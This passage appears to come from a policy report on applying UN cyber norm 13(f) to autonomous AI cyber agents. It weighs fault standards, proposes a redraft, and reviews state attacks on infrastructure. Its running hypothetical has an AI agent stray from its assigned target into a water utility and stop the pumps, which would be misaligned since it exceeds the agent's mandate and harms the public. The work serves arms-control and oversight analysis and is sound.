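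States have also left much of the law untested in public. In the speech *International Law and Stability in Cyberspace*, Egan (2016), the US State Department's legal adviser, described a "relative vacuum" of public state practice on cyber operations. Customary law develops from what states do and their belief that the law requires it, so governments that keep their cyber operations secret contribute little to it. Kaljurand accepted that the thresholds for force and for a breach of sovereignty were complex but thought states could apply them case by case, as they do elsewhere in international law.

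#### Does a stray agent break any law?

Suppose the agent in the water utility example tests a few commands, stops the pumps, and leaves a town without water for several hours, but nobody is hurt. Most governments would probably not call this a use of force. The principle of non-intervention does not fit well either, since lawyers usually take it to require coercion, an attempt to compel a state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Nobody in the service that sent the agent wanted to force the town's government to do anything.

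The remaining possibility is that the service violated sovereignty. It probably did if international law protects a state's territory against intrusions of this kind, but the United Kingdom has opposed applying such a rule to cyberspace. On the British view, one could argue that the service broke no rule of international law, and norm 13(f) would then not cover the incident.

A deliberate attack on the same utility is much easier to bring under the norm, because a hostile purpose helps to establish coercion. Because of the qualifier, the norm protects least against the accidents that autonomy makes more likely. Governments that affirm that 13(f) covers AI agents could reduce this problem by also naming the legal obligation they think a stray agent breaches, though states that disagree about sovereignty may find that difficult.

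### "Intentionally damages"

Damage plainly includes wrecking a pump and probably includes erasing the software that runs it. Secretly copying files is not damage, and neither is pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access to a system in order to disrupt it later. An agent could keep hidden access to a power grid for a year without doing anything this wording forbids.

Autonomy makes "intentionally" the hardest word in the norm to apply. Neither the official who approved the operation nor the operator who started the agent chose the utility as a target. They both wanted design files from an engineering company. The developer, who wanted an agent that makes good use of any password it finds, did not choose the utility either.

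The agent itself selected the utility's machines and sent the commands, and its log might contain a plan to do so. But norm 13(f) is about what a state does, so anyone who looks for the intention in the agent would have to explain why a program's plan counts as the state's intention. The law of state responsibility offers a partial analogy, since it treats an official's acts in that role as the state's own even when the official exceeds instructions. An AI agent's choices might count in the same way if the agent resembles an official. If it resembles a missile with a faulty guidance system, they would not, and the inquiry would return to the people who launched it. States have not settled on either comparison.

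A more practical question is what the people responsible wanted, knew or should have foreseen. Lawyers distinguish several degrees of fault, and whether a straying agent breaches the rule depends on which one applies. The table applies four tests to three versions of the incident, each ending with the town's water cut off.

| Test | What an accuser has to show | Nobody checked what the company's network was connected to | Trials had shown the agent crossing into customers' networks, and the service used it anyway | An officer saw the agent inside the utility and let it carry on |
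|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | The service wanted to damage or disrupt the utility | Not met | Not met | Met only if the officer wanted the disruption |
| Knowledge | The service was practically certain that disruption would follow | Not met | Not met | Met if the officer understood what the commands would do |
| Recklessness | The service was aware of a serious risk and took it without good reason | Not met | Met | Met |
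| Foreseeable risk | A competent service would have seen the risk and taken steps against it | Probably met | Met | Met |

A strict test of intention is the easiest for governments to accept, because it leaves them blameless for almost any accident. But a red line for autonomous agents that used this test would prohibit almost nothing. Extending the test to knowledge would also cover an officer who watches an agent cause damage and does nothing. There is some precedent for this, since one proposal during the first OEWG to prohibit damaging infrastructure covered acts done "knowingly or intentionally". The extended test would still excuse a service whose agent works too fast for anyone to watch.

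A recklessness standard covers a service that ignored its own trials, but it also puts services that test their agents carefully at a disadvantage, because they can be blamed for taking risks they knew about, while a service that tests nothing can say it was unaware. A foreseeable-risk standard removes the advantage of not testing. For example, an engineering company that designs pumps is likely to have connections to the utilities that run them, and a competent service would have checked for them.

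The drawback is that governments would have to accept blame for carelessness, which intelligence agencies will resist, and would need some shared idea of what a competent service does. Governments might also fear being blamed for every accident, though limiting the duty to reasonable steps partly addresses that. If the service had mapped the company's connections, barred the agent from using any that led outside, and tested the barrier, it would not be at fault when an undocumented link bypassed it. Under strict liability, the state would be responsible even then.

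Foreseeable risk is the best of the four tests for a rule about agents that choose their own targets. It focuses on the decision to launch, which a person still makes. It can also be judged from the agent's design and instructions, although outsiders will rarely see them.

### "Otherwise impairs the use and operation"

A hospital that cannot open its patient records is impaired even if all its machines still work, so these words cover attacks that overload a service, lock its data or switch it off without breaking anything.

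In the 2015 sentence, the drafters probably meant "intentionally" to apply to both "damages" and "otherwise impairs". The word "otherwise" suggests that damage is one way of impairing infrastructure, and it would be strange to excuse an accident that destroyed the pumps but condemn one that paused them. Kerry's version, which spoke of activity that "intentionally damages or impedes the use" of infrastructure, also fits this narrower reading better. But because "otherwise impairs" has no adverb of its own, a literal reader could conclude that impairment counts even when it is accidental. A stray agent that stopped the pumps would then meet this part of the norm although nobody intended it, provided that the operation also breached international law. A drafter should not rely on this literal reading.

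The norm sets no minimum level of impairment. This matters for AI agents because steps that look harmless can disrupt old industrial equipment. An agent that tries one password on hundreds of machines may lock out the staff who need them, and scanning can crash a fragile controller. If a utility's engineers detect an intruding agent and shut the pumps down as a precaution, the agent has caused the interruption without sending the pumps a single command. A test of foreseeable risk would probably count that interruption against the agent's operators, even if they said the utility chose to stop, because shutting down is a normal response to an unknown intruder.

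China wants the norm to cover theft as well as impairment. In 2025 it asked for a final report saying that states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure or "destroy or steal important data" from it, and in July 2026 it made a similar proposal to the Global Mechanism. The United States had its own, narrower norm against stealing data. It concerned trade secrets and other confidential business information that a state takes to give its companies a competitive advantage, and did not cover ordinary espionage.

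Under the 2015 text, the agent in the water utility can copy the plant's diagrams and leave, but under China's wording the copying alone could break the rule, depending on what counts as important data. China's version has a practical advantage, because theft can prepare the way for sabotage and an agent that may not take data has less reason to enter. But it would also forbid much of what intelligence services do, so governments that use cyber agents for spying are unlikely to support it.

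### "To provide services to the public"

The final words concern what a system does for people, whoever owns it. A private company that supplies a town's water serves the public as much as a municipal one does. A system that serves only its owner has a weaker claim to protection, even if a government has included it in its list of critical sectors. Lin used similar reasoning to reject the claim that Iran's uranium enrichment programme was critical infrastructure, arguing that it was not vital to the nation's functioning.

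In the example, the norm covers the pumps but not the engineering company's design office. The company's maintenance server is harder to classify. If the utility cannot run its pumps safely without that server, disabling it would impair a public service even though the agent never left the company's network. A rule that only barred the agent from the utility's own machines would not prevent this.

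The phrase doesn't specify whose public. Kerry had spoken of "another country's" infrastructure, but the 2015 norm could also apply to a government that cuts off a service to its own population. A drafter writing a red line between states would want to restore Kerry's limit.

### The guidance of 2021

The sixth GGE added five paragraphs to norm 13(f), numbered 42 to 46 in the United Nations report. They leave the norm's wording unchanged, but parts of them are more useful for autonomous operations than that wording.

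Paragraph 42, which gives the experts' reasons for protecting infrastructure, repeats the norm's words about damage and impairment but leaves out the qualifier about international law. Their stated concern therefore also covers lawful operations, even if the norm does not.

Paragraph 43 of the guidance calls critical infrastructure a national asset and lists what a state could lose if it were "significantly" impaired or damaged, from human life to economic development and national security. That word is the closest the guidance comes to setting a minimum level of harm, but it appears in a description of possible consequences and does not excuse smaller disruptions.

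Paragraph 44 leaves each state to decide what is critical on its own territory, so an AI agent may enter a system whose status its operators cannot check. Kaljurand reported that some participants in the 2014–15 talks feared that publishing lists of critical infrastructure would make it more vulnerable. She thought publication would increase confidence and clarity between states, provided the details remained classified.

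Paragraph 45 lists example sectors, starting with health care because of the pandemic. The United States had warned the first OEWG that naming particular sectors might prioritize some issues over others.

Paragraph 46 is the most useful for autonomous operations. Its advice on national policies and laws covers cyber activities that "may impact" another state's critical infrastructure or essential public services. "May" refers to a risk, so the advice applies before an operation starts, whether or not anyone intends harm. A service about to release an agent into the network of a utility's contractor could hardly deny that the operation may affect the utility.

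The same paragraph also helps answer the circularity objection. In it, the experts ask states to keep such activities consistent with the norm and, separately, in accordance with their legal obligations. They would not have needed to mention both if the norm added nothing to the law, which suggests that they expected governments to do more than avoid illegality. This isn't conclusive, since UN texts often repeat themselves and the same experts wrote that norms do not limit lawful action. Kastelic lists Australia and the United States among the states that wanted to expand the guidance on norms 13(f), (g) and (h), and a sentence about agents that select their own targets would fit well after paragraph 46.

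### A redraft for autonomous operations

The following version keeps the structure of norm 13(f). Bold type marks new wording.

> **In peacetime,** a State should not conduct or knowingly support **an autonomous cyber operation** that damages **another State's** critical infrastructure, or otherwise impairs the use and operation of **that** infrastructure to provide services to the public, **if the State intended this result or failed to take reasonable steps against a foreseeable risk of it. This expectation extends to operations that international law does not otherwise prohibit, but does not affect the right of self-defence.**

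| Wording of 2015 | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No limit in time | Adds "In peacetime" | Adopts the American reading and leaves war to the law of armed conflict |
| "ICT activity" | Becomes "an autonomous cyber operation" | Leaves operations under human direction to norm 13(f) |
| "contrary to its obligations under international law" | Deleted, with a new final sentence | Covers a stray agent even if states disagree about sovereignty |
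| "intentionally" | Replaced by intention or a failure to take reasonable steps | Applies one test of fault to damage and impairment alike |
| "critical infrastructure" | Limited to another state's; the second mention becomes "that infrastructure" | Follows Kerry's version and paragraph 46 |

The last sentence would be the hardest to negotiate because it openly departs from the principle that norms do not limit lawful action. A government that values that principle would have to make an exception for autonomous agents. Without the sentence, however, the principle would bring back the old qualifier. States unwilling to go that far could keep the 2015 reference to international law and also declare that carelessly releasing an agent into another state's infrastructure breaches their obligations, but this would help only among the states that made the declaration.

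The redraft leaves out data theft, so China would probably find it too narrow. It also allows an agent to enter a water utility's systems and look around, as long as the water keeps running. Prohibiting entry as well would make the rule easier for engineers to build into an agent, but fewer intelligence services would accept it.

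## What states have done since 2015

On 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report. The same day, attackers took control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. Ukraine blamed Russia, and the United States and Britain later blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Russia, whose expert had joined the consensus on norm 13(f) in the summer of 2015, denied involvement.

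Better drafting will help little if governments can easily ignore the norm. The Ukrainian blackout suggests that they do ignore it, but the wider record is less clear because many state operations against other countries' infrastructure took place during a war or stopped short of damage.

### Damage outside war

The attack on Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025 is the clearest case. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyber response teams, reports in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* that the attackers wrecked control equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms during snow and low temperatures. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, which kept generating electricity. The attackers also tried to erase the computers of a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, but security software blocked the attempt.

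CERT Polska later disclosed a third part of the attack in its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). The attackers had also entered a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, and shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. The operators reacted quickly and nobody lost heating. Investigators took more than three months to work out that the attackers had come in through a private mobile network.

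The attackers' servers and routers matched those of a group that security companies call Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. CERT Polska could not determine whether Sandworm, a group linked to the GRU, had also taken part. According to the Polish government's *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure*, Poland's prime minister had already blamed groups linked to Russian services. On 13 July 2026 the EU and Britain went further and named Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the accusations baseless and said Russia never hears any evidence for them, according to AFP's *Russia slams 'baseless' EU accusations of cyber attacks* (2026).

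The accusers gave different grounds:

- **Poland.** The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) described Russia's actions as violating both international law and established norms of responsible behaviour, without naming a particular rule or norm.
- **The EU.** In EEAS's *Cyber / Russia*, published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EU condemned the sabotage and then urged all states, including Russia, to adhere to the UN norms and respect international law.
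- **Britain.** The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* called the attack reckless and irresponsible and mentioned neither law nor the UN norms. It also said that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, where the Polish investigators wrote of heat.

A week later, the EU came closer to citing norm 13(f). At the Global Mechanism's first plenary, it said that using proxies, such as criminals and private companies, goes against the UN norm "not to target the critical infrastructure of others" (EEAS, *EU Statement*, 2026). It then gave this as a reason for its accusations against Russia.

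If Russia carried out the Polish attack, it is one of the clearest cases under norm 13(f). The attackers meant to destroy the equipment, and under the norm's wording damage is enough even if the public never notices. The only condition left to dispute is whether the attack broke international law.

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 fits the norm less well. The attackers hid destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The software copied itself across networks and within hours disabled shipping terminals, a drug manufacturer and hospital computers in the United States. A White House assessment estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. In February 2018 Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and Britain said it disregarded Ukrainian sovereignty, but neither invoked the norm.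 Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov dismissed the charge as part of a "Russophobic" campaign, according to a Reuters report cited in Periskopi's *Russia denies Britain's allegations of Moscow's involvement in cyber attacks*.

Much of NotPetya's damage was spillover onto systems other than the intended target. The people who released it probably never thought about a hospital in Pennsylvania, so it is doubtful that they "intentionally" damaged one. That makes NotPetya the nearest precedent for an AI agent that strays into a water utility. Russia's accusers condemned the decision to release software that would spread out of control, without trying to show that Russia had selected each victim. The same decision would fail a test of foreseeable risk.

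### Damage during war

The Ukrainian blackout of 2015 was arguably part of a war. Russia had annexed Crimea the year before and was backing separatists in eastern Ukraine, although it denied being a party to the fighting. In December 2016, a second attack cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. After the full-scale invasion of 2022, there was no doubt that the two countries were at war. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts how Sandworm timed power disruptions to coincide with missile strikes.

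On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe to a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's armed forces used the network, as did a German manufacturer that monitored 5,800 wind turbines through it. The turbines kept running, but the manufacturer lost remote contact with them as a side effect of the attack on Ukraine's communications. Polish grid operators also lost contact with wind farms almost four years later, when attackers targeted the farms directly. In May 2022 the EU blamed Russia for the Viasat attack and described its behaviour as contrary to what all UN members expect of a responsible state. Russia has consistently denied conducting such operations.

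In the next case, the United States hardly denied the accusation against it. On 3 January 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, while parts of the city were without power. President Trump said the lights had gone off "due to a certain expertise" that the United States has. *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this claim of credit unprecedented. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), the head of US Cyber Command told the Senate that his staff had integrated "cyber effects and intelligence" into the operation.

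None of this establishes that hackers caused the blackout. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) reports that power came back at several substations within two hours, which a former US Air Force cyber officer thought unlikely if aircraft had bombed them. But the state power company, Corpoelec, named two substations that it said the attack had severely damaged, according to a statement recorded by Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm. RUSI attributes the outage to jamming and to graphite bombs, which disable electrical grids, possibly combined with a cyber operation. CyberScoop notes that Trump later credited a device he called a "discombobulator". Corpoelec's complaint was about the whole raid, and the company described the outage as part of a plan to kidnap the president.

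Public accounts of American cyber operations in the war with Iran are even vaguer. Days after the strikes began on 28 February 2026, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Dan Caine, said that space and cyber operations had disrupted "communications and sensor networks", according to Nextgov's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026). That description could refer to either a military radar network or a telephone company that serves millions of civilians.

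Norm 13(f) doesn't clearly cover any of these wartime operations, and the American reading excludes them altogether. If the norm does apply in wartime, whether an operation violates it depends on the law of armed conflict, to which the norm adds very little.

### Access gained but not used

The best-known case of pre-positioning is a Chinese campaign that Microsoft named Volt Typhoon. In February 2024 American agencies reported that the hackers had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and stayed in some for at least five years. The agencies judged that the choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage. China replied that the United States had invented the story. Rudd told senators in 2026 that Chinese operators burrow into American infrastructure to be ready to attack in a crisis. In New Kerala's *US Cyber and Special Ops Now Central to Modern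 Warfare*, Katherine Sutton, a senior Pentagon official, calls this a threat to national security. There is no public evidence that the hackers have switched anything off.

The United States has reportedly done something similar. In June 2019 the New York Times quoted anonymous officials who said the country had planted "potentially crippling malware" in Russia's power grid. GZERO Media (2019) compared this to mining a harbour and thought the officials had leaked the information to warn Russia not to attack American infrastructure. A government that uses pre-positioning as a deterrent has good reason not to call it a breach of the norm when another government does it.

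The norm's wording does not cover hidden access on its own, though the Polish attack shows how little separates such access from damage. Someone was inside the large heating plant's network between March and July 2025, stealing passwords and looking for industrial control systems, but CERT Polska could not confirm that it was the same group that attacked in December. At some of the wind and solar farms, the attackers changed the settings of control computers on 8 December and then waited until 29 December. A government that found them in between could not have pointed to any damage.

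| Operation | Accused state's answer | What the accusers said | Does norm 13(f) clearly cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power cuts, 2015 and 2016 | Russia denied it | The United States brought criminal charges against GRU officers | Only if the fighting since 2014 does not count as war |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russia denied it | Reckless; disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty | Doubtful for the spillover |
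| Viasat, 2022 | Russia denied it | Contrary to what UN members expect of a responsible state | No, because it was part of an invasion |
| Volt Typhoon, made public in 2023 | China called it an American invention | A threat to national security | No, because there was no damage |
| Polish energy sites, 2025 | Russia denied it | Poland cited law and norms; Britain called it reckless | Yes, if the attack broke international law |
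| Caracas blackout, 2026 | The United States claimed credit but did not explain the method | Venezuela's power company called it part of a kidnapping | No, because it was part of a military raid |

### Does the norm restrain anyone?

Sceptics can point out that the states with the most capable hackers all accepted the norm and have all since hacked into other countries' infrastructure. The attack in Poland came five months after the second OEWG had reaffirmed all eleven norms by consensus. Accusers seldom mention the norm by name, which may mean they doubt it carries weight. Sanctions do not seem to deter Russia either. The EU sanctioned nine people and four organisations in July 2026, and Peskov told AFP that Russia has learned to circumvent sanctions and will continue to do so.

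Defenders of the norm first point out that few destructive attacks outside war have become public in more than ten years. According to CERT Polska, the December attack was the first purely destructive attack on Poland's energy sector. It was also the first destructive act publicly attributed to Static Tundra, although the group had shown an interest in energy companies for years. The group could presumably have done damage earlier, so something held it back.

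Accusations have also become more specific. In 2018 the British and American statements on NotPetya did not mention the UN norms. In 2022 the EU referred to the expectations of UN members, and in July 2026 it told a UN meeting that there is a norm against targeting other states' infrastructure. Some accusations have also had consequences. Estonia, with the support of every EU member, kept the Russian company Positive Technologies out of the Global Mechanism. The EU said this was because the company supported Russian operations.

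Russia's denials fit this more hopeful reading. Peskov disputed the evidence and did not argue that a state may sabotage a heating plant in peacetime. But a denial is easy to make, and a government that cared only about avoiding sanctions would issue the same one. Trump's remark about Caracas is harder for the defenders to explain, since a president who thought it shameful to darken a foreign capital would not boast about it. They can answer that the United States reads the norm as applying only in peacetime, and that on this reading the boast did not admit breaking it.

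These cases are limited evidence because the public knows of only a tiny part of what states do. According to New Kerala, Rudd said the United States alone carried out more than 8,000 cyber missions in 2025. Many must have been defensive or ordinary spying, but outsiders cannot tell how many involved a power grid or how many proposed missions lawyers stopped.

Published totals of cyber incidents don't show how often states have broken norm 13(f), because they can include scans that found nothing as well as break-ins that stopped a turbine. Holyrood's *UK sanctions destructive Russian cyber hackers targeting critical services* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre dealt with more than 200 incidents involving critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and that it believes about 75 per cent were linked to hostile states. *Securing Cyberspace for Peace*, a UNIDIR study (Mraz,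 2026), cites a figure of over 420 million attacks on infrastructure worldwide in a year.

Detection is uneven as well. Poland had a skilled team that spent months investigating one turbine, while an expert told Axios that Venezuela may not have the data to establish what happened to its substations. In 2019 President Maduro blamed an American attack for a blackout across at least 18 Venezuelan states, during which 26 people reportedly died. According to RUSI, most experts attribute the blackout to a fire on the transmission lines and years of neglect. A count of known attacks therefore misses real ones in countries that cannot investigate, and may include accidents.

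Nobody can settle whether the norm has restrained states, because nobody can observe a world without it. Comparing the years before and after 2015 is a poor substitute, because far more equipment is now online and far more states have hackers. Serious escalation was already uncommon before the norm. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, written by some of the researchers who want states to apply the norms to AI agents, observes that decades of cyber operations between rivals have rarely led to it. If states were already showing restraint before 2015, the norm can't fully explain it.

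If Russia was behind the Polish attack, the norm was not enough to stop a government that had just reaffirmed it. It is harder to show that the norm has ever stopped an operation. That would take evidence such as the minutes of a meeting at which officials cancelled one because of the norm, and such records stay secret for decades. The accusations show that governments find the norm useful for condemning rivals, which has some value, but they don't show that it restrains anyone.

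### What states have avoided, and why

States have attacked sectors that the UN experts listed as examples of critical infrastructure, including electricity, heating and communications. NotPetya also spilled over into hospitals, and in 2024 the United States charged a North Korean military intelligence hacker with using ransomware against American hospitals.

States do seem to have kept the harm below a certain level. No government has publicly shown that another used a cyber operation, outside war, to black out a whole country for days or to poison a city's water. There is also no confirmed case of a cyber operation that disabled a nuclear power's command and control systems, though both sides would hide such an incident. Existing restraint looks more like an unwritten limit on damage than a ban on certain targets, which is a problem for supporters of a target-based red line. A rule that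 put every power station off limits to AI agents would require states to give up more than they have so far been willing to.

Fear of retaliation seems to explain governments' restraint better than the norm does. If the norm were the main cause, governments would probably spare the listed sectors in weak and strong countries alike. But Ukraine, which has no treaty allies, has suffered far worse cyberattacks than Poland, which belongs to NATO. The comparison is imperfect because Ukraine has been fighting Russia for most of the period.

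Fear of retaliation might also explain why China has not used its access to American utilities, but a simpler explanation is that attackers usually reveal and lose hidden access by using it, so it makes sense to save it for a war. Saving access for a war is not evidence that China respects the norm, and China could use that access on the first day of a crisis.

Lack of means, rather than the norm, probably explains more of states' restraint than diplomats acknowledge. Just Security, citing the Carnegie researcher Jon Bateman, reports that Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the invasion, as the hackers used up the tools and access they had prepared. Iran's state hackers were fairly quiet early in the 2026 war, and CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* suggests that air strikes and Iran's own internet blackout may have deprived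 them of the equipment and connections they needed. RUSI adds that cyber operations are harder to scale and control than bombs.

### What cheaper autonomous operations would change

A lack of means restrains states, and AI agents would weaken this restraint more than any other. Skilled people are scarce, so a state has to choose where to use them. Just Security argues that an attacker with autonomous agents could target every energy company in a country at the same time.

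The December 2025 sabotage at Polish wind and solar farms was at least partly automated, and its methods were simple. The attackers damaged devices in the order of their network addresses, mostly by logging in with factory-set passwords. When an attempt failed at one address, they did not continue to the next ones on that part of the network. Where a control computer had a different password, they tried to break it, failed, and left the machine undamaged. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote most of one of the data-erasing programs, but there is no sign that AI was choosing the steps. An AI agent that met the same obstacles could look for another password or route, so a similar attack by an agent might damage some of the equipment that survived this one.

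The same investigators calculated that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid. The attackers may have chosen targets small enough to avoid a serious response, or those may have been the only ones they could get into. A better tool might change little in the first case but could change a great deal in the second.

Governments would still fear retaliation, since sanctions and counterattacks do not depend on whether a person or a program carried out the attack, but that fear would restrain them less reliably. Officials who fear retaliation can cancel an operation or keep it small, and Just Security credits part of the past restraint to human operators who could pause or abort. An agent that moves faster than people can follow may do the damage before officials know they risk retaliation. Cheap agents would also put sophisticated attacks within reach of criminal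 gangs, which have no power grid that a victim could attack in return.

There is little evidence that the norm prevented attacks when they were expensive, so cheaper attacks would do little to weaken it. Any influence it has comes through people, such as a lawyer who objects to a plan or a minister who does not want to face an accusation at the UN. They can still forbid an operation, but they cannot object to a target that an agent picks when no one is supervising it. A service that would not order an officer to stop a foreign steam turbine therefore has to build the same restriction into the agent before launch, and test that the agent still follows it after finding a working password.

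## Choosing which targets to protect

An engineer who has to keep an AI agent away from other countries' critical infrastructure first needs to know what counts as critical. Norm 13(f) lets each state decide. The UN Security Council affirmed the same principle in resolution 2341, as *International Cooperation to Mitigate Cyber Operations against Critical Infrastructure* (Kastelic, 2021) points out. An agent that moves through servers in five countries may therefore have to respect five definitions, and some governments keep the details of theirs secret.

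### American, European and Chinese definitions

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), US law defines the term as systems so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. But the government applies it across 16 sectors, including commercial facilities. *Commercial Facilities Sector*, a page from CISA, the US agency for cyber and infrastructure security, places casinos, film studios, campgrounds, zoos, marathons and professional sports leagues in that sector. Including places that draw crowds made sense after the attacks of September 2001, when American planners were thinking mainly about terrorists, but it is less useful as a guide to what a foreign hacker should leave alone.

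The EU's definition is newer and narrower. Its Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 replaced a 2008 law that covered only energy and transport. The new directive covers whatever is needed to provide an essential service in eleven sectors, including drinking water, health, banking, food and space, and it gave member states until July 2026 to identify the organisations that provide those services. A companion law on cyber security, the NIS2 directive, covers 18 sectors, including postal services and chemicals, but neither law lists casinos or film studios.

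China's 2021 regulations cover critical *information* infrastructure, meaning important networks and computer systems. They list eight fields, from energy and water to e-government and the defence industry, and allow for others. A system also qualifies if a leak of its data could seriously endanger national security or the public interest, which fits China's wish to extend norm 13(f) to data theft. Regulators notify the operators they select, but China does not publish a list of them.

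| | United States | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Losing the system would be debilitating for security, the economy, or public health or safety | The system is necessary for a service that society, the economy, public health or the environment depends on | Destruction, failure or a data leak could seriously endanger national security, the economy or the public interest |
| Sectors | 16 | 11 | Eight named, others possible |
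| Casinos and film studios | Included | Not included | Not named |
| Defence industry | Included | Not a listed sector | Included |
| Who picks the facilities | Federal government, mainly from nominations by US states | Member states | The regulator of each sector |

Even one government can have trouble applying its own definition. According to the Congressional Research Service, a US database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco had listed its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York had listed subway stations separately. Government inspectors could not be sure that the database contained the facilities that mattered.

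The legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr objected in Just Security in 2015 that this breadth made the new norm unclear. Eichensehr cited North Korea's attack on Sony and an Iranian attack on the Las Vegas Sands casino company, and thought many countries would be surprised that the United States counted either as an attack on critical infrastructure. One government could therefore break the norm in another's eyes without realising it, and the two could end up arguing over an attack on a casino as if it were an attack on a power grid. Eichensehr asked the UN experts to agree on a definition for international use, but they did not.

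Cutting every national list down to the same few sectors would leave out some that particular countries depend on. Kastelic gives the example of Mauritius, which may count tourism as critical because so much of its income comes from visitors. Countries also depend on the same infrastructure to different degrees. Losing one submarine cable would do little harm to Germany, but Kiribati told the UN in July 2026 that the first one to reach its capital had landed the year before. Its delegate said that protecting such connections is existential for a country with so few.

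### The sectors that states singled out at the UN

Iran and Cuba suggested during the second OEWG that states negotiate common definitions of cyber security terms, and El Salvador suggested that they share their national ones. Most delegations that spoke about scope simply named the sectors that worried them. Kastelic found four in the records:

- **Health care:** Switzerland, Israel, Bangladesh, Ireland and Sierra Leone.
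- **The public core of the internet,** meaning the technical systems that the whole network needs in order to work: India, the Netherlands and Canada.
- **Elections:** the Netherlands, Singapore, Iraq and the EU.
- **Civil aviation:** Israel, Singapore, Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

The emphasis has shifted. An earlier draft report of the first OEWG stressed health, finance and elections. At the Global Mechanism's plenary in July 2026, UNIDIR recorded particular concern about undersea cables, satellites and data centres. Health care came up in all three settings, and in July the EU suggested protecting it as a topic for the thematic groups in December.

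The United States had reason to warn the first OEWG about giving some sectors precedence. If the text leaves out water supplies, a government may conclude that other states care less about protecting them, and an attacker may cite the omission to justify an attack. The 2021 experts stated that naming some sectors does not condone attacks on the rest. That disclaimer is enough for a norm that covers an open-ended class of targets, but a prohibition that applies only to a fixed list permits attacks on any sector it leaves out, even if the drafters add the same disclaimer.

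### Accepting each state's own list

The simplest draft would bar autonomous agents from disrupting any system that its host state has designated as critical. The UN already leaves that designation to each state, so states would not have to negotiate a definition. Kiribati could protect its cable and Mauritius its hotels, and each could update its choice without other states' approval.

The approach fails when the attacker cannot find out what a state has designated. For example, an intelligence service cannot program an agent to avoid designated Chinese systems if only their operators and regulators know which ones they are. In 2015 the UN experts encouraged states to share the categories of infrastructure they consider critical, but a category is much less precise than a list of systems.

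It also rewards governments for designating too much, since an extra entry has little downside for them and constrains only foreigners. A government could add its intelligence agency's data centre or its entire state network. The American and Chinese definitions already include the defence industry, and targets with military users raise separate difficulties. A state that promised to respect any list, however long, would let its rivals decide how far its own services could operate. Few governments would accept that in a binding rule.

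Drafters could reduce both problems by protecting only what a state had declared in advance and limiting how much it could declare. But once they start negotiating the limit, they lose the main advantage of national lists.

### Agreeing on one closed list

A closed list would be the same for every country, so small states would get the same protection as large ones and every developer would work from the same text. The draft might bar autonomous agents from disrupting systems in six sectors only: health care, energy, water, transport, finance and telecommunications. Eichensehr's request for an international definition and China's July proposal to name protected sectors both lend some support to this approach.

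The nearest precedent between rivals is the list of off-limits infrastructure that President Biden gave President Putin in Geneva on 16 June 2021. It covered all 16 sectors that the United States designates as critical infrastructure. A few weeks earlier, ransomware gangs that American officials linked to Russia had forced the Colonial fuel pipeline and the meat producer JBS to shut down. Biden told reporters that certain infrastructure should be off limits "period, by cyber or any other means", according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Reuters reported that the two presidents agreed to have experts work out specific understandings about what was off limits.

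Biden named every sector, which avoided the problem of precedence that American diplomats had raised at the UN. But on its face the list put casinos and campgrounds out of bounds, which was more than Russia or any other state was likely to accept. Verdict noted that all 16 sectors had suffered cyberattacks in recent years. Putin answered that most of the world's attacks came from the United States and other countries. There is no public record of Russia giving a list in return.

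Experts from the two governments met. In July 2021 the REvil gang attacked the software company Kaseya and, through it, as many as 1,500 businesses. In September another gang, BlackMatter, which had promised to spare critical infrastructure, locked the computers of New Cooperative, a grain business in Iowa. New Cooperative protested that it was part of the food supply, one of the 16 sectors. The gang replied that the company was too small to be critical. In January 2022 Russia arrested 14 suspected members of REvil at the Americans' request. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and by April a Russian official was complaining that Washington had closed the channel.

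In 2021, CFR thought such talks could produce modest but significant results within a few years, despite the total lack of trust. The war ended the talks before that prediction could be tested. The New Cooperative case is more useful to a drafter because it shows that two sides can agree on the word "food" and still disagree about whether it covers a particular grain elevator. Every sector on a closed list has a similarly disputable boundary. "Finance" could mean anything from the system that settles payments between banks to a bank's job listings page.

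India and Pakistan avoided that argument by listing places. Under an agreement they signed on 31 December 1988, neither may take any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. Every 1 January since 1992, each has given the other the latitude and longitude of its sites, including in 2026, less than eight months after the two countries fought for four days. The agreement mentions no particular weapon, so it would cover a cyberattack that wrecked a reactor, but probably not an agent that copied a reactor's files or shut the reactor down without damaging it.

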